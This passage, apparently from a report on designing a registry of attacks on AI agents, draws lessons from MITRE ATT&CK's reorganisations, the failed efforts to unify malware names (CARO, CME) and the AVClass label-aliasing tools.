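Dependence on one funder would be harder to fix. The expected expiry of a single contract nearly stopped new CVEs with a day's notice, although companies and governments worldwide relied on them. A technique registry would cost far less to run, but a smaller project can close without anyone stepping in to fund it. AI companies are the obvious donors, but they have an interest in how the registry describes attacks on their products. Governments have less of a commercial stake but can change priorities after an election.

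Several funders would bring more negotiation and more possible conflicts of interest, but no single funder could close the registry or dictate its decisions. A reasonable rule would limit each funder to a third of the budget and require the registry to publish every funding agreement. The registry should also release its data under a licence that lets anyone copy it, and arrange for a second organisation to keep a current copy, with the right to continue issuing identifiers if the registry stops.

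## Changing a hierarchy of techniques without breaking its users

A registry has to reorganise its entries as the field changes, and each reorganisation can break software and reports that use the old codes. MITRE has been managing this problem with ATT&CK for more than ten years. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). By October 2026, the Enterprise part, which covers company networks, had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics. Separate parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

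### Four levels

ATT&CK describes attackers' behaviour at four levels. The example of a procedure below comes from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's aim at that stage | Getting hold of passwords and other login details |
| Technique | How the attacker achieves the aim | Copying login details out of the operating system |
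| Sub-technique | A more specific way of doing so | Reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins |
| Procedure | What a particular attacker did | Using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and copy its memory |

The codes follow the hierarchy, so T1562.001 is a sub-technique of T1562. Codes for tactics start with TA. MITRE lists procedures as examples on a technique's page and doesn't give them codes. Many named attacks on language models are about as specific as a procedure, so adding a layer beneath ATLAS would mean assigning codes at a level where ATT&CK has none.

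### What gets in and who decides

MITRE bases ATT&CK on attacks seen in the real world. Strom and colleagues note that ATT&CK isn't an exhaustive list of ways to attack software. In July 2020, MITRE (2020) withdrew five techniques for "lack of in the wild use". ATT&CK had examples for one of them, Multiband Communication, but MITRE decided they didn't fit the idea behind the technique.

Outsiders can propose techniques for ATT&CK and send evidence, but MITRE's staff make the final decisions. "Compromise Client Software Binary", for example, entered ATT&CK in 2020 through an outside contribution. MITRE's notes for April 2026 credit about 60 people and organisations, and the October notes credit 12.

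ATT&CK can be slow to cover new attacks because MITRE waits for real use before adding them. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reports that version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. Willison had named prompt injection four years earlier, but MITRE had less reason to hurry because ATLAS already covered it.

### Revoked, deprecated and deleted entries

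A revoked entry has a named replacement. In April 2026, for example, MITRE revoked "Default Credentials" in the industrial part and replaced it with a sub-technique of the new "Insecure Credentials". A deprecated entry is out of use and has no replacement. A deleted entry is removed from the data, so a program that looks up its code finds nothing.

MITRE can restore a deprecated ATT&CK technique but not a revoked one. It publishes ATT&CK in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, and the STIX rules reproduced in *3.4 Versioning* forbid any later version of a revoked object. According to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*, version 18 restored a mobile technique for abusing accessibility features that MITRE had deprecated in version 7. In version 20, MITRE restored another mobile technique, "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means",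 which had last appeared in version 11 and had been out of use for four years.

Neither "revoked" nor "deprecated" fits a technique that MITRE splits, since a revocation names only one replacement. In 2020, MITRE divided "Scripting" into sub-techniques for different scripting languages and labelled the old entry deprecated, so a program that read only the label would conclude that nothing had replaced it. A similar problem arose in October 2020, when MITRE deprecated PRE-ATT&CK, a separate catalogue of attackers' preparations, and moved the content into two new tactics. MITRE added a description to each old entry saying where its content had moved, which helps a human reader more than a program.

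With each release, MITRE publishes a list of changes in JSON for programs and a version for people that shows the old and new wording. The release notes separate new, revoked, deprecated and deleted entries from those with a new version number and those with only small corrections. MITRE has given each technique a version number since October 2018. A new name or a change of scope raises the first part of the number, such as from 1.0 to 2.0. A program can therefore warn a company that a technique it cites may have changed meaning, even if the technique's ID is the same.

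### Sub-techniques in 2020

Before 2020, ATT&CK had only one level of techniques. PowerShell, a single scripting tool, was on the same level as "Brute Force", which covers many ways of guessing passwords. In the July 2020 release, MITRE reduced 266 Enterprise techniques to 156 and added 272 sub-techniques.

MITRE's release notes give the origin of each new entry, so readers can use them as a remapping table. Some old references need only a new code, while others require somebody to reread the report that made them:

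| Change | Example | How to update an old reference |
|---|---|---|
| A technique became a sub-technique | PowerShell | Replace the code |
| Two techniques merged | "New Service" and "Modify Existing Service" became "Windows Service" | Replace both codes with one |
| The scope narrowed | "API Hooking" became "Credential API Hooking" | Check that the attacker was stealing login details |
| A technique split | "Scripting" | Find out which scripting language the attacker used |
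| MITRE separated out part of a technique | "Password Spraying", from "Brute Force" | Keep the old code or choose the more specific one |
| MITRE withdrew a technique without replacing it | "Hypervisor" | Cite the old release |

PowerShell needed a new code although the behaviour was the same, because the code of a sub-technique contains its parent's number.

MITRE published a test version in March 2020, more than three months before the final one. It then found that it had wrongly given new codes to two techniques, "Traffic Signaling" and "Indicator Removal on Host", and restored the old ones. It also removed a redirect from "Commonly Used Port" to T1571, "Non-Standard Port". Anyone who followed that redirect would have relabelled attacks through ordinary ports (numbered channels for network traffic) as attacks through unusual ones. MITRE deprecated "Commonly Used Port" instead. Companies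 that had updated their rules in March had to correct them, but most users were unaffected.

### The end of Defense Evasion

Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, for attackers who hide from working security tools, and Defense Impairment, for attackers who disable or damage those tools.

D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* summarises a talk in which Cat Self of MITRE said the tactic was being split because it had more than 45 techniques and had become a "dumping ground". Self also argued that a tactic should be an attacker's goal, while evading defences is something attackers do throughout an attack. That argument only weakly supports this particular split, because attackers also try to stay hidden throughout an attack. A better reason is that the two halves need different responses. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April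 28* (2026) explains that analysts have to search for further evidence of a hidden attacker, but should immediately contain one who has disabled a security tool.

The split also removed T1562, "Impair Defenses". MITRE merged it with two of its sub-techniques, T1562.001 and T1562.006, into T1685, "Disable or Modify Tools". It revoked the other sub-techniques of T1562 and reissued them under new codes. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that MITRE published a crosswalk in JSON and CSV to help users find the new codes.

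### Updating one detection rule

A detection rule is a search that security software runs on a company's logs, raising an alert when it finds a match. Suppose a company wrote a rule that raises an alert when somebody switches off the antivirus software, and tagged it with TA0005 (Defense Evasion) and T1562.001. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how to update such a rule in Elastic's security software:

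1. Find the rule on the coverage page, where Elastic flags outdated codes.
2. Replace T1562.001 with T1685.
3. Replace TA0005 with TA0112, the code for Defense Impairment, because switching off the antivirus disables a defence.
4. Update any saved searches and charts that use the old codes.

Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to update their own. When they edit a rule, they can choose only version 19 codes.

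The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. Each alert stores the codes its rule had when it fired, so changing the rule doesn't change old alerts. To see the rule's full history, an analyst has to search for both T1562.001 and T1685. T1685 is also broader than T1562.001 because it includes blocking the signals that security tools rely on, which used to have its own code, T1562.006. A rise in alerts under the new code could simply reflect this wider scope.

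### The code that changed its meaning

Stealth kept the code TA0005. A search for that code therefore returns alerts about disabling defences as well as hiding, but the alerts about disabling defences stop once a company updates its rules. A drop in TA0005 alerts in May 2026 may be due to that update rather than a change in what attackers are doing.

Elastic suggests searching for TA0005 or TA0112 to find both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Defense Impairment alerts. That search also returns new Stealth alerts, because they have the same identifier, TA0005, as the old Defense Evasion alerts. Elastic also stores the tactic's name in each alert, so searching for the name "Defense Evasion" or the identifier TA0112 would exclude the Stealth alerts.

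MITRE's choice kept searches for TA0005 working, whereas a search for a retired code would find no new alerts until someone edited it. But people may take years to notice that a search returns slightly wrong results, and they would notice much sooner if it returned nothing.

The change also left a link in ATLAS out of date. Three months after the split, the July 2026 file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) still has a tactic called Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) that links to TA0005. MITRE last modified that entry in April 2025. The link still works, but it stores only a code and a web address, so it doesn't show which version of the tactic MITRE meant.

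The damage here is probably small, because ATLAS describes its tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which is close to Stealth. But a program could use the link to translate ATLAS techniques into ATT&CK tactics. If MITRE added a technique for switching off an agent's monitoring software under AML.TA0007, the program would translate it as Stealth, when it belongs under Defense Impairment.

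The ATLAS entry on exploiting software flaws to evade defences has the same problem. It links to T1211, which MITRE has renamed from "Exploitation for Defense Evasion" to "Exploitation for Stealth". Using a flaw to disable a defence now has its own code, T1687. MITRE runs both catalogues and still missed these changes, so other organisations that link to ATT&CK probably have stale links too.

### A deletion that did not happen

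At the same talk, MITRE proposed deleting "Modify Registry" (T1112), the technique of changing settings stored in the Windows registry. MITRE had reviewed all 269 procedures recorded under the technique and found that attackers almost always changed the registry as a step towards something else, such as keeping their access or running a program. On this view, T1112 describes a procedure and should not be a technique.

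ATT&CK kept the technique T1112 (Modify Registry) in version 19. Splunk's *Windows Modify Registry Risk Behavior* lists it under Defense Impairment, a tactic introduced in that version. Deleting T1112 would have removed a code that many rules and reports used, and someone would have had to reread the evidence behind each reference to find the right replacement. A registry of agent attacks could close such an entry to new examples and leave the old ones in place.

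### The Advisory Council

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an Advisory Council for ATT&CK. It advises on strategy, content, methods, quality standards, transparency and the programme's long-term survival. MITRE calls it independent, but it has no governing authority, and MITRE promises only to consider its recommendations. The announcement doesn't commit MITRE to publishing those recommendations or explaining why it rejects any of them.

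Two of the 12 members work for MITRE, including the head of ATT&CK. Six come from companies that sell security products or services: Microsoft, Google, Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. The other four come from JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, the US agency CISA and Purdue University. Vendors know how a change will affect their products, but they gain from a catalogue that suits those products. Only two members work for organisations that mainly use security tools. That seems too few, because customers have to rewrite their own rules after a change.

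### Criticism of ATT&CK

A common criticism is that ATT&CK's techniques are too broad for measuring how well a company can detect attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid gaps in detecting specific ways to carry them out. This criticism comes from inside MITRE, which runs both the center and ATT&CK.

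Strom and colleagues had already warned against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. In their example, an attacker can look up a computer's network settings with a program called ipconfig.exe or with a PowerShell command. A company that watches only for ipconfig.exe covers just part of the technique. They argue that anyone who claims coverage should be able to explain which procedures it includes. That is reasonable for careful users, but neither a chart of covered techniques nor a technique's identifying code shows which procedures are covered.

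Before MITRE introduced sub-techniques, the security company Tripwire criticized ATT&CK's content as ad hoc and called for formal principles for structuring it. Tripwire considered sub-techniques necessary, but only a first step. The problems with Defense Evasion support this criticism, since MITRE put dozens of techniques under a tactic that later failed to meet its own definition. But strict principles would not have prevented every later change, because attackers also develop new methods.

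MITRE's control of ATT&CK is harder to assess. One organisation can change codes that companies around the world have built into their software, and those companies have little choice but to follow. They can more easily leave MITRE's product tests, which are separate from the catalogue. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of companies taking part in the Enterprise tests fell from 30 in 2023 to 11 in 2025. Leaving the tests doesn't remove ATT&CK codes from a company's products.

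MITRE presented its plan for the split about six months ahead, published a map of the proposed changes and asked for comments. According to D3 Security, MITRE had already decided that the change was necessary, and the discussion was about how to make it. The plan still changed: "Modify Registry" survived, and the tactic first called "Impair Defenses" became "Defense Impairment". Central control also let MITRE publish one official crosswalk, without which each security company might have remapped the old codes differently.

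### Rules for an AI registry

Adding an entry rarely breaks anything, but moving or splitting one can, so an AI registry should issue new identifiers every week and reorganise old entries at most twice a year. ATT&CK's main releases have come out in April and October since 2021, with small corrections in between, according to MITRE's *Version History*. ATLAS now publishes monthly, which suits new techniques but gives users little time to adapt to a reorganisation. The registry should publish a draft of any large change, with a crosswalk, three months ahead. MITRE's 2020 test version showed that users and maintainers can catch serious errors in that time.

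Withdrawn entries should stay readable. If a technique splits, the redirect from its old code should list every successor and explain how to choose between them. Cataloguers should also be able to undo a merge. They may decide that "line jumping" and "tool poisoning" are one technique and change their minds a year later, so permanent revocation, as in STIX, would be too rigid.

A registry should never reuse a code for a different category or technique. When it splits a category, it should retire the old code and give each part a new one. When it splits a technique, the part that contains the reference example can keep the old code, provided the entry records when its scope narrowed, so that readers know to check citations from before that date.

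A link to an entry in another catalogue should store the entry's code, its name, and the release they came from. If ATLAS had stored "TA0005, Defense Evasion, version 18", a program could have reported the mismatch on the day version 19 came out.

An AI registry should also include attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has used in the real world. ATT&CK can wait for real-world use before adding a technique because it mainly helps defenders look for what attackers already do, but people who build benchmarks or review papers need an identifier as soon as an attack is public. A separate field could record the date and evidence of the first known real-world use, so that defenders could search for only the attacks that have been used. An entry should stay in the registry even if that field remains empty, since an attack that nobody uses this year may become practical when agents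 gain new tools.

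## Why antivirus companies never agreed on malware names

MITRE can reorganise ATT&CK because other organisations follow its codes. Nobody has ever had that position in naming malware (viruses, worms and other harmful programs). Antivirus companies have had a common naming scheme since 1991 and tried a common numbering system in 2005. Both were voluntary, and the companies still give the same file different names.

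The antivirus researcher Bontchev describes a user who ran several scanners that reported the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought she had five viruses, and when she removed one and the other four disappeared too, she concluded that they had gone into hiding.

### What the 1991 scheme settled

Bontchev, Alan Solomon and Friðrik Skúlason wrote the scheme for the Computer Antivirus Researchers Organization (CARO), an informal group of specialists. Its first version had four parts, according to G DATA's *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019): family, group, major variant and minor variant. Later versions added others. The name {W32,W97M}/Beast.41472.A shows the main ones:

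| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | {W32,W97M} | The virus runs on 32-bit Windows and in Word 97 |
| Family | Beast | Its code resembles that of other members of the family |
| Length | 41472 | It adds this many bytes to a file |
| Variant | A | It was the first of its family that researchers found |

The format requires only the family and the variant. It was a success, and G DATA found that most companies use the same or similar parts, though often with their own terms and in a different order.

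The scheme did not determine which name a particular sample should get. Bontchev points out that two scanners can call the same virus Win32/MyDoom.BQ and Win32/MyDoom.ED and both comply with the rules. eWeek's *Yaha Worm Wreaks Confusion* reports a similar case, in which different companies named a new version of the Yaha worm Yaha.J, Yaha.K and Yaha.L.

At first the three authors filled this gap themselves by meeting at conferences and choosing a name for each virus. They stopped when the number of known malware programs passed about 10,000, and by the mid-2000s it was approaching 250,000. The committee also had no power to make companies adopt its names, as Virus Bulletin (1994) acknowledged, and many CARO members could not even impose a name on their own employers. CARO generally favoured the name chosen by whoever first isolated the malware, but unlike zoology it let others reject a poor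 name, which leaves room for endless argument.

### A number instead of a name

In October 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security launched Common Malware Enumeration (CME), with MITRE running it. MITRE described CME as a neutral index and not as a naming scheme. Companies could keep their own names and were asked only to mention the CME number as well. Beck (2006), in *The CME Process*, explains how a threat got its number:

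1. A member company uploaded a sample of a serious new threat to a closed server.
2. If nobody else had made a request in the past two hours, the server issued a number and alerted the other members.
3. If somebody had, the server withheld the number and listed the recent requests, and the members compared the samples.
4. If they agreed that the threats were the same, both requests shared one number. Otherwise the company overrode the block and got a new one.

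The numbers were random, so nobody could guess the next one and use it without asking. They also contained no date, because CVE users had been drawing wrong conclusions from the year in CVE identifiers, according to MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration Initiative Press Q&A*.

One number covered all the harmful files in an outbreak, but the test for sameness was strict. Any difference in the code, even of one byte, made a separate threat, unless the malware had generated the difference at random or somebody had only compressed the file differently. Companies often drew coarser lines. MITRE's *News & Events (2006 Archive)* (2006) lists their names for three versions of Kukudro, a piece of malware for Microsoft Word:

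| CME number | McAfee | Kaspersky | Symantec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME-745 | Kukudro.a | Lafool.i | Kukudro.A |
| CME-476 | Kukudro.b | Lafool.j | Kukudro.A |
| CME-136 | Kukudro.c | Lafool.j | Kukudro.A |

Symantec's name "Kukudro.A" covered all three numbers, so a customer who saw it could not tell which one applied, even by looking it up in a table.

### One worm with at least 17 names

In January 2006 a worm spread through email attachments. On the third day of each month, it overwrote documents on the computers it had infected. Moore and Shannon, in *The Nyxem Email Virus*, estimate that it infected between 469,507 and 946,835 computers by 1 February. They counted at least 17 names in active use, including these:

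| Who used the name | Name |
|---|---|
| F-Secure | Nyxem.E |
| Sophos | Nyxem-D |
| Microsoft | Mywife.E |
| McAfee | MyWife.d |
| Symantec | Blackmal.E |
| CA | Blackmal.F |
| Trend Micro, Fortinet | Grew.A |
| Panda | Tearec.A |
| A task force of security professionals | Blackworm |
| News media | Kama Sutra |

MITRE's news archive dates the number CME-24 to 24 January. The worm began infecting computers on 15 January, and in most countries its spread peaked between the 16th and the 18th, so the number came too late to stop companies from choosing different names. But it came ten days before the worm first destroyed files, so it could still help people coordinate their warnings.

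In DShield's *What's the threat?*, an incident handler noted that F-Secure reported that a worm destroyed files, but several other companies, writing about the same worm under other names, did not mention this. Anyone who read only one of those other descriptions would have missed the most important fact about the worm.

People who used the number found it useful. In WeLiveSecurity's *The great anti virus conspiracy* (2006), an employee of the antivirus company ESET says it helped in conversations with people whose products used other names. In The Register's *Virus names likely a lost cause* (2006), a researcher at MessageLabs, an email security company, reports hearing the same from customers. These are recollections, and nobody measured how much time or data the number saved.

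Not everyone adopted the number. Beck herself told the news site SecurityFocus that CME-24 was "very functional" but "not very sexy". Journalists preferred "Kama Sutra", although no major security company used that name. India had more infections than any other country, and its computer emergency team mentioned CME-24 in its January alert but left it out of a later warning.

### Why MITRE stopped issuing numbers

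CME had issued about 23 numbers by its public launch. It issued 39 in total (Seltzer, 2008, *CME RIP*), the last in January 2007.

MITRE's *News & Events* explains that after late 2006, attackers moved from worldwide outbreaks to smaller, targeted attacks, so the public had less need for common identifiers. Seltzer thinks CME was badly timed from the start, because confusion is worst in the first hours of an outbreak, when MITRE could not yet know whether it would grow enough to deserve a number. A Kaspersky researcher told Seltzer that the company was receiving tens of thousands of unique samples a day, which no committee could compare by hand.

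These explanations are compatible. CME could handle a few big outbreaks a year, and when those became rare, it had little left to number. MITRE tried to widen CME's scope in November 2006 to the most common viruses in circulation, but its news pages record only one more number after that.

At CME's launch, Bontchev called it "impossible to achieve" because of the number of viruses (eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception*, 2005). He was right about the volume. Solomon objected that CME had only added another name (eWeek's *CME Malware Naming System Never Had a Chance*). That objection is weaker, because the extra name came with a list of the others.

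### Measuring the disagreement

Some disagreements are only about names. If one company says "Blackmal" whenever another says "Nyxem", a program can translate between them. But translation can't resolve disagreements about which samples belong together, such as the one over Kukudro.

Maggi, Bellini and colleagues looked for the second kind in *Finding Non-trivial Malware Naming Inconsistencies* (2011). They took the names that four major antivirus companies gave to 98,798 malware samples and represented each company's naming as a graph. They then defined inconsistency between two graphs and calculated two measures of the companies' overall disagreement. They found inconsistencies that nobody could have inferred from the wording of the names.

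The problem has continued. G DATA, an antivirus company, complained in *Malware family naming hell is our own fault* (2021) that no institution had a complete list of malware names and their definitions. By mid-2025, the VirusTotal service could check a file with 73 antivirus programs at once, according to *RawMal-TF* (2025). The programs all examine the same file, so any differences in their results can't come from having different samples.

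In an example from *ClarAVy* (2025), six products correctly assigned one file to the Andromeda family, also called Androm, Gamarue and Wauchos. Another product called it only a trojan and a backdoor, and another wrongly assigned it to the Zbot family. Researchers often settle such cases with programs, such as AVClass, that combine the labels. *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that these programs can pass on an error that several products share. A registry of AI attacks faces the same risk if it treats a name as correct because many papers use it, since the papers may have copied it from each other.

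### Five causes, and how well the evidence supports them

The first cause is speed. A researcher at the security company iDefense told the Taipei Times (2006) that competing companies have no time to discuss names during an outbreak, and the dates of the Nyxem outbreak fit this account. Bontchev adds that changing a name is expensive once it has appeared in press releases and printed documentation. But speed can't be the whole cause, because Bontchev also says that names were already confused when only a few dozen viruses existed. Attacks on AI agents rarely need to be named so quickly. For example, Trail of Bits already knew the name "tool poisoning" when it published "line jumping".

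Automatic labels are a better-documented cause, because anyone can read them in the products' output. In one outbreak of the Bagle worm, Ikarus reported "Bagle.gen", a label for the whole family, and McAfee reported "New Poly", which omits the worm's name (eWeek's *No Solution at Hand for the Malware Naming Mess*). A product can block a file without a more specific label. Bureau and Harley, two ESET researchers, wrote in 2008 that generic detection and the growing number of samples had made naming nearly useless. Products that flag text as "prompt injection" work similarly, so a registry should not treat their alerts as evidence of which technique an attacker used.

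Companies also rely on different evidence, which is their best reason for using separate names. Some companies gave the 2006 worm a new family name, Grew, because it destroyed files, while earlier versions had flooded websites with traffic. F-Secure kept it in the Nyxem family because it shared code and techniques with those versions. Both choices are reasonable, and requiring one name would have hidden a real difference in analysis.

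However, the defence explains only some of the names. F-Secure, Microsoft and Symantec all gave the worm the letter E, which suggests that they saw it as the fifth version of a known worm. They apparently agreed on the analysis, and their names differed only because each company already had its own name for the family. Both cases occur among the names for attacks on AI agents. "Line jumping" records a difference in timing that Trail of Bits considered important, but "tool metadata poisoning" and "tool description poisoning" appear to be different wordings of the same idea.

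### How shared code joins unrelated families

Code reuse makes the boundaries of a family uncertain even when companies follow the same rules. Bontchev gives CARO's test for whether two programs, A and B, are related. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

½ × [ *s*(A,B) / (*length of B* − *N* + 1) + *s*(B,A) / (*length of A* − *N* + 1) ]

Here *s*(A,B) is the number of *N*-byte sequences in A that also occur in B, where *N* is about 12 to 16. Programs that score above a threshold of 0.5 to 0.6 count as related, while unrelated programs usually score 0.05 or less.

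Suppose A and B are each 1,000 bytes long and have nothing in common, so their score is 0. Somebody then copies all of A and all of B into a third program, X, which is 2,000 bytes long. With *N* set to 16, A contains 985 sequences and X contains 1,985. The score for A and X is ½ × (985/1,985 + 985/985), or about 0.75, and the score for B and X is the same. Under CARO's rules, two programs that are both related to a third belong to one family, unless they infect files in fundamentally different ways. A company would therefore put A and B in the same family only if it had seen X.

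This shows that the rules can produce disagreement, but not how often they did. Jailbreaks that combine several methods could easily cause the same disagreement. A registry can avoid this by comparing each new attack with a fixed reference example, because a combined attack then can't cause two older entries to merge.

### Commercial interest

The SecurityFocus article, which The Register republished, reported that companies seemed less willing to cooperate on a virus the more media attention it got. Its example is MSBlast, also known as Blaster, Lovesan and Poza. Virus Bulletin had already noted in 1994 that marketing departments did not always like their technical staff meeting competitors. Zeltser, in *Assigning Descriptive Names to Malware*, suggests that web searches for the worm name "Conficker" may have brought visitors to the company that coined it, but admits not knowing which company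 that was.

None of this shows that companies kept their own names to make money. The worms that attract the most attention also tend to spread fastest, so haste alone could explain why they have so many names. Companies also cooperated with each other in other ways. CME members shared samples, and several antivirus companies accepted a competitor's invitation to a conference call about Nyxem. Commercial interest is a plausible cause, but it has the weakest evidence of the five.

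The incentive to coin new names may matter more for attacks on AI, where security companies often introduce a name in the same post as a product. But academic researchers have a custom of citing earlier work, which antivirus companies lacked. A paper that calls GCG by another name can still cite the paper that introduced it, so the discoverers get credit whatever the attack is called. An antivirus company that adopted a competitor's name got little in return. Citation doesn't remove the incentive to present a small variant as a new attack, though.

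### Files have hashes, but techniques don't

Antivirus companies disagreed about what to call the same file, even though they could tell at once that it was the same by calculating its hash, a checksum that is practically unique to a file. People who name AI attacks lack this advantage.

A hash is much less useful for an attack written in ordinary language. An attacker can reword a hostile tool description endlessly, and each version has a different hash even though the technique is the same. CME's rule about single-byte differences would give each wording its own number. Compressing a malware file also changes its hash, but analysts can often unpack the file and compare the code inside. They can't recover an original text from a reworded description in the same way. A registry of techniques therefore has to start by deciding which different samples belong together, a harder question that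 antivirus companies faced only when they sorted files into families.

According to Bontchev, researchers largely solved the identification problem for macro viruses, which live in documents. They shared a program, with components from several competing companies, that produced data identifying a virus, and they posted the data for each new one to a mailing list. Another program compared a new macro virus with a well-kept collection and listed the ten most similar ones. A researcher then usually had to examine one to five of these by hand.

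Nobody managed to do this for malware in general. Bontchev thought it would take an independent team of experts, but almost everyone qualified already worked for an antivirus company. There was also no easy way to decide who could be trusted with the collection. An independent team would be easier to form in AI security, where many experts work at universities, but it would still be hard to decide whom to trust with the collection.

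### What to expect from a standard for AI attacks

A standard will probably fail if researchers and companies have to give up their own names to follow it. Antivirus companies adopted CARO's format, which took little effort, but kept their own names. Even CME, which required a smaller change, had mixed results. MITRE's *News & Events (2007 Archive)* (2007) lists the names that 17 companies used for the Storm worm, CME-711, two days after it got its number. Three had added the number to their own name for it.

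A registry of AI attacks should therefore ask authors only to print an identifier next to whatever name they prefer. Such a registry has a better chance than CME did because an identifier that arrives a month late would still be useful for years. Worm outbreaks were often over before a CME number could help, but people still discuss prompt injection four years after Willison named it.

The registry could also give authors a reason to request an identifier. When an author submits an attack, a program could return the ten most similar reference examples, as the tool for macro viruses did. Authors would learn before publication whether someone had already described their attack, which would help them more than a rule about names. Companies that use their own name for an attack to sell protection against it will probably join last, but the registry can list those names as aliases without the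 companies' agreement.

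## Linking names that will not be unified

Antivirus companies kept their own names for the same malware, so researchers comparing their products had to translate between the names. The usual tool is an alias table, which lists the names that refer to the same thing and lets everyone keep their own. Malware has too many names for people to maintain such a table entirely by hand.

### How AVClass reads antivirus labels

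Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues (2016), in *AVCLASS*, automated much of this work. Their program, AVClass, takes the labels that antivirus products gave a file and picks the most likely family name, without needing the file itself. In their example, ten products had labelled one file:

1. AVClass removed copied labels. BitDefender's label was "Gen:Adware.Solimba.1" and Emsisoft's was the same with "(B)" added, so the two counted as one.
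2. It cut off the endings that some products use for things like rule numbers, then split each label into tokens at the punctuation. BitDefender's label became "Gen", "Adware", "Solimba" and "1".
3. It dropped generic tokens, such as "Adware", and very short ones. Only "solimba" remained of BitDefender's label.
4. It looked up the remaining tokens in its alias table and replaced "solimba" with "firseria".
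5. It counted the products that used each token, ignored tokens that only one product used, and chose the most common. Firseria got five votes and Outbrowse two.

Without the alias table, Solimba would have won with three votes, and Firseria would have tied with Outbrowse on two.

AVClass builds its list of generic tokens from files whose families are already known. It treats a token as generic if the token isn't a known family name and appears in the labels of more than eight families. The default list has 288 tokens. A similar list for attacks on AI agents would have "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" among its first entries.

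### Finding aliases by counting

AVClass finds aliases by checking how often two tokens appear in the labels of the same files. For tokens *a* and *b*, it calculates

alias(*a*, *b*) = (*number of files with both a and b*) / (*number of files with a*)

If more than 20 files have both tokens and the result is above 0.94, *a* becomes an alias for *b*. If the result is above 0.94 in both directions, the less common token becomes the alias. The threshold is below 1 to allow for naming errors.

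The example below uses names for the 2006 Nyxem worm, with invented counts. In each row, *b* is "nyxem", which appears in the labels of 1,000 files.

| Token *a* | Files with *a* | Files with both | alias(*a*, *b*) | alias(*b*, *a*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blackmal | 400 | 384 | 0.96 | 0.38 | "blackmal" becomes an alias for "nyxem" |
| grew | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.24 | The names stay separate |
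| tearec | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.02 | Too few files to decide |

The result needs to be high in only one direction. This helps link names that few products use, but it can also erase real distinctions. For example, if every file in a small subfamily also carried the larger family's name, AVClass would record the subfamily's name as an alias for the larger family.

### How accurate the aliases are

Sebastián and colleagues tested AVClass on five datasets whose families were known. The F1 scores below, out of 100, measure how well its groups matched those families. The last column shows the result of a simple vote on the complete labels.

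| Dataset | Automatic lists | Handmade lists | Complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 93.9 | 91.8 | 56.6 |
| Malheur | 91.5 | 94.2 | 84.2 |
| MalGenome | 80.2 | 78.8 | 88.3 |
| Malsign | 79.0 | 90.5 | 26.9 |
| Malicia | 62.3 | 79.2 | 4.6 |

The two best scores are probably somewhat too high, because Sebastián and colleagues chose the alias thresholds that worked best on Drebin and Malheur, and Drebin's families were already based on antivirus labels.

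The low score for Malicia is largely due to one missing alias. AVClass did not link "smartfortress" to "winwebsec", the family that 59% of the files belong to, and adding that link by hand raised the score by 18 points. MalGenome treats six versions of the DroidKungFu family as separate families, while antivirus labels generally don't distinguish them. When Sebastián and colleagues counted the six as one family, MalGenome's score rose to 92.6.

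The handmade alias list had only 133 pairs, against 4,332 in the automatic one, but the handmade lists did better on three of the five datasets. A registry of AI attacks could likewise get much of the benefit by checking the aliases of its most common names by hand.

AVClass also can't supply a name that the companies haven't given. It found no family name for 19% of the 7.3 million files in the largest collection.

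### What AVClass2 changed

AVClass discarded everything in a label except the family name. *AVCLASS2* (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020) keeps the other useful parts as tags for the malware's class, behaviour and file properties. It also keeps tokens it doesn't recognise and marks them as unknown, so a new family can show up in the results before anyone has added it to the taxonomy.

The most useful change for a registry is AVClass2's distinction between "implies" and "equivalent". Suppose a million files have the family tag "virut", seven million have the class tag "virus", and every virut file is also tagged as a virus. The measure is 1.00 from virut to virus but 0.14 in the other direction, so AVClass2 adds "virus" to anything tagged "virut", but not the reverse. It treats two tags as equivalent only if the measure reaches 0.94 both ways.

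AVClass2 doesn't apply this distinction everywhere. When both tokens are family names, or an unknown token implies a family name, it still creates an alias from a one-way relation, so it can lose a subfamily. In one test it made "cryptominer", a general word for software that mines cryptocurrency, an alias for the family Coinhive.

That test used a collection of Android files and produced 1,163 changes to the taxonomy and rules. Sebastián and Caballero would have made 11 of them (0.9%) differently. They checked the changes themselves and acknowledge that their review was subjective and may have missed errors.

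The test also exposed homonyms. Sebastián and Caballero had filed "patch" as a type of file, but AVClass2 found that it implied a class of unwanted software, and the tool had no rule for a file type implying a class. Investigation showed that the token referred to apps that modify other apps. A registry could also flag unexpected relations and have a person check for a second meaning.

AVClass and AVClass2 were equally accurate at naming families when given the same lists. Newer lists raised AVClass's F1 score by two or three points on three of five datasets and lowered it by two points on another.

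### Names for hacking groups

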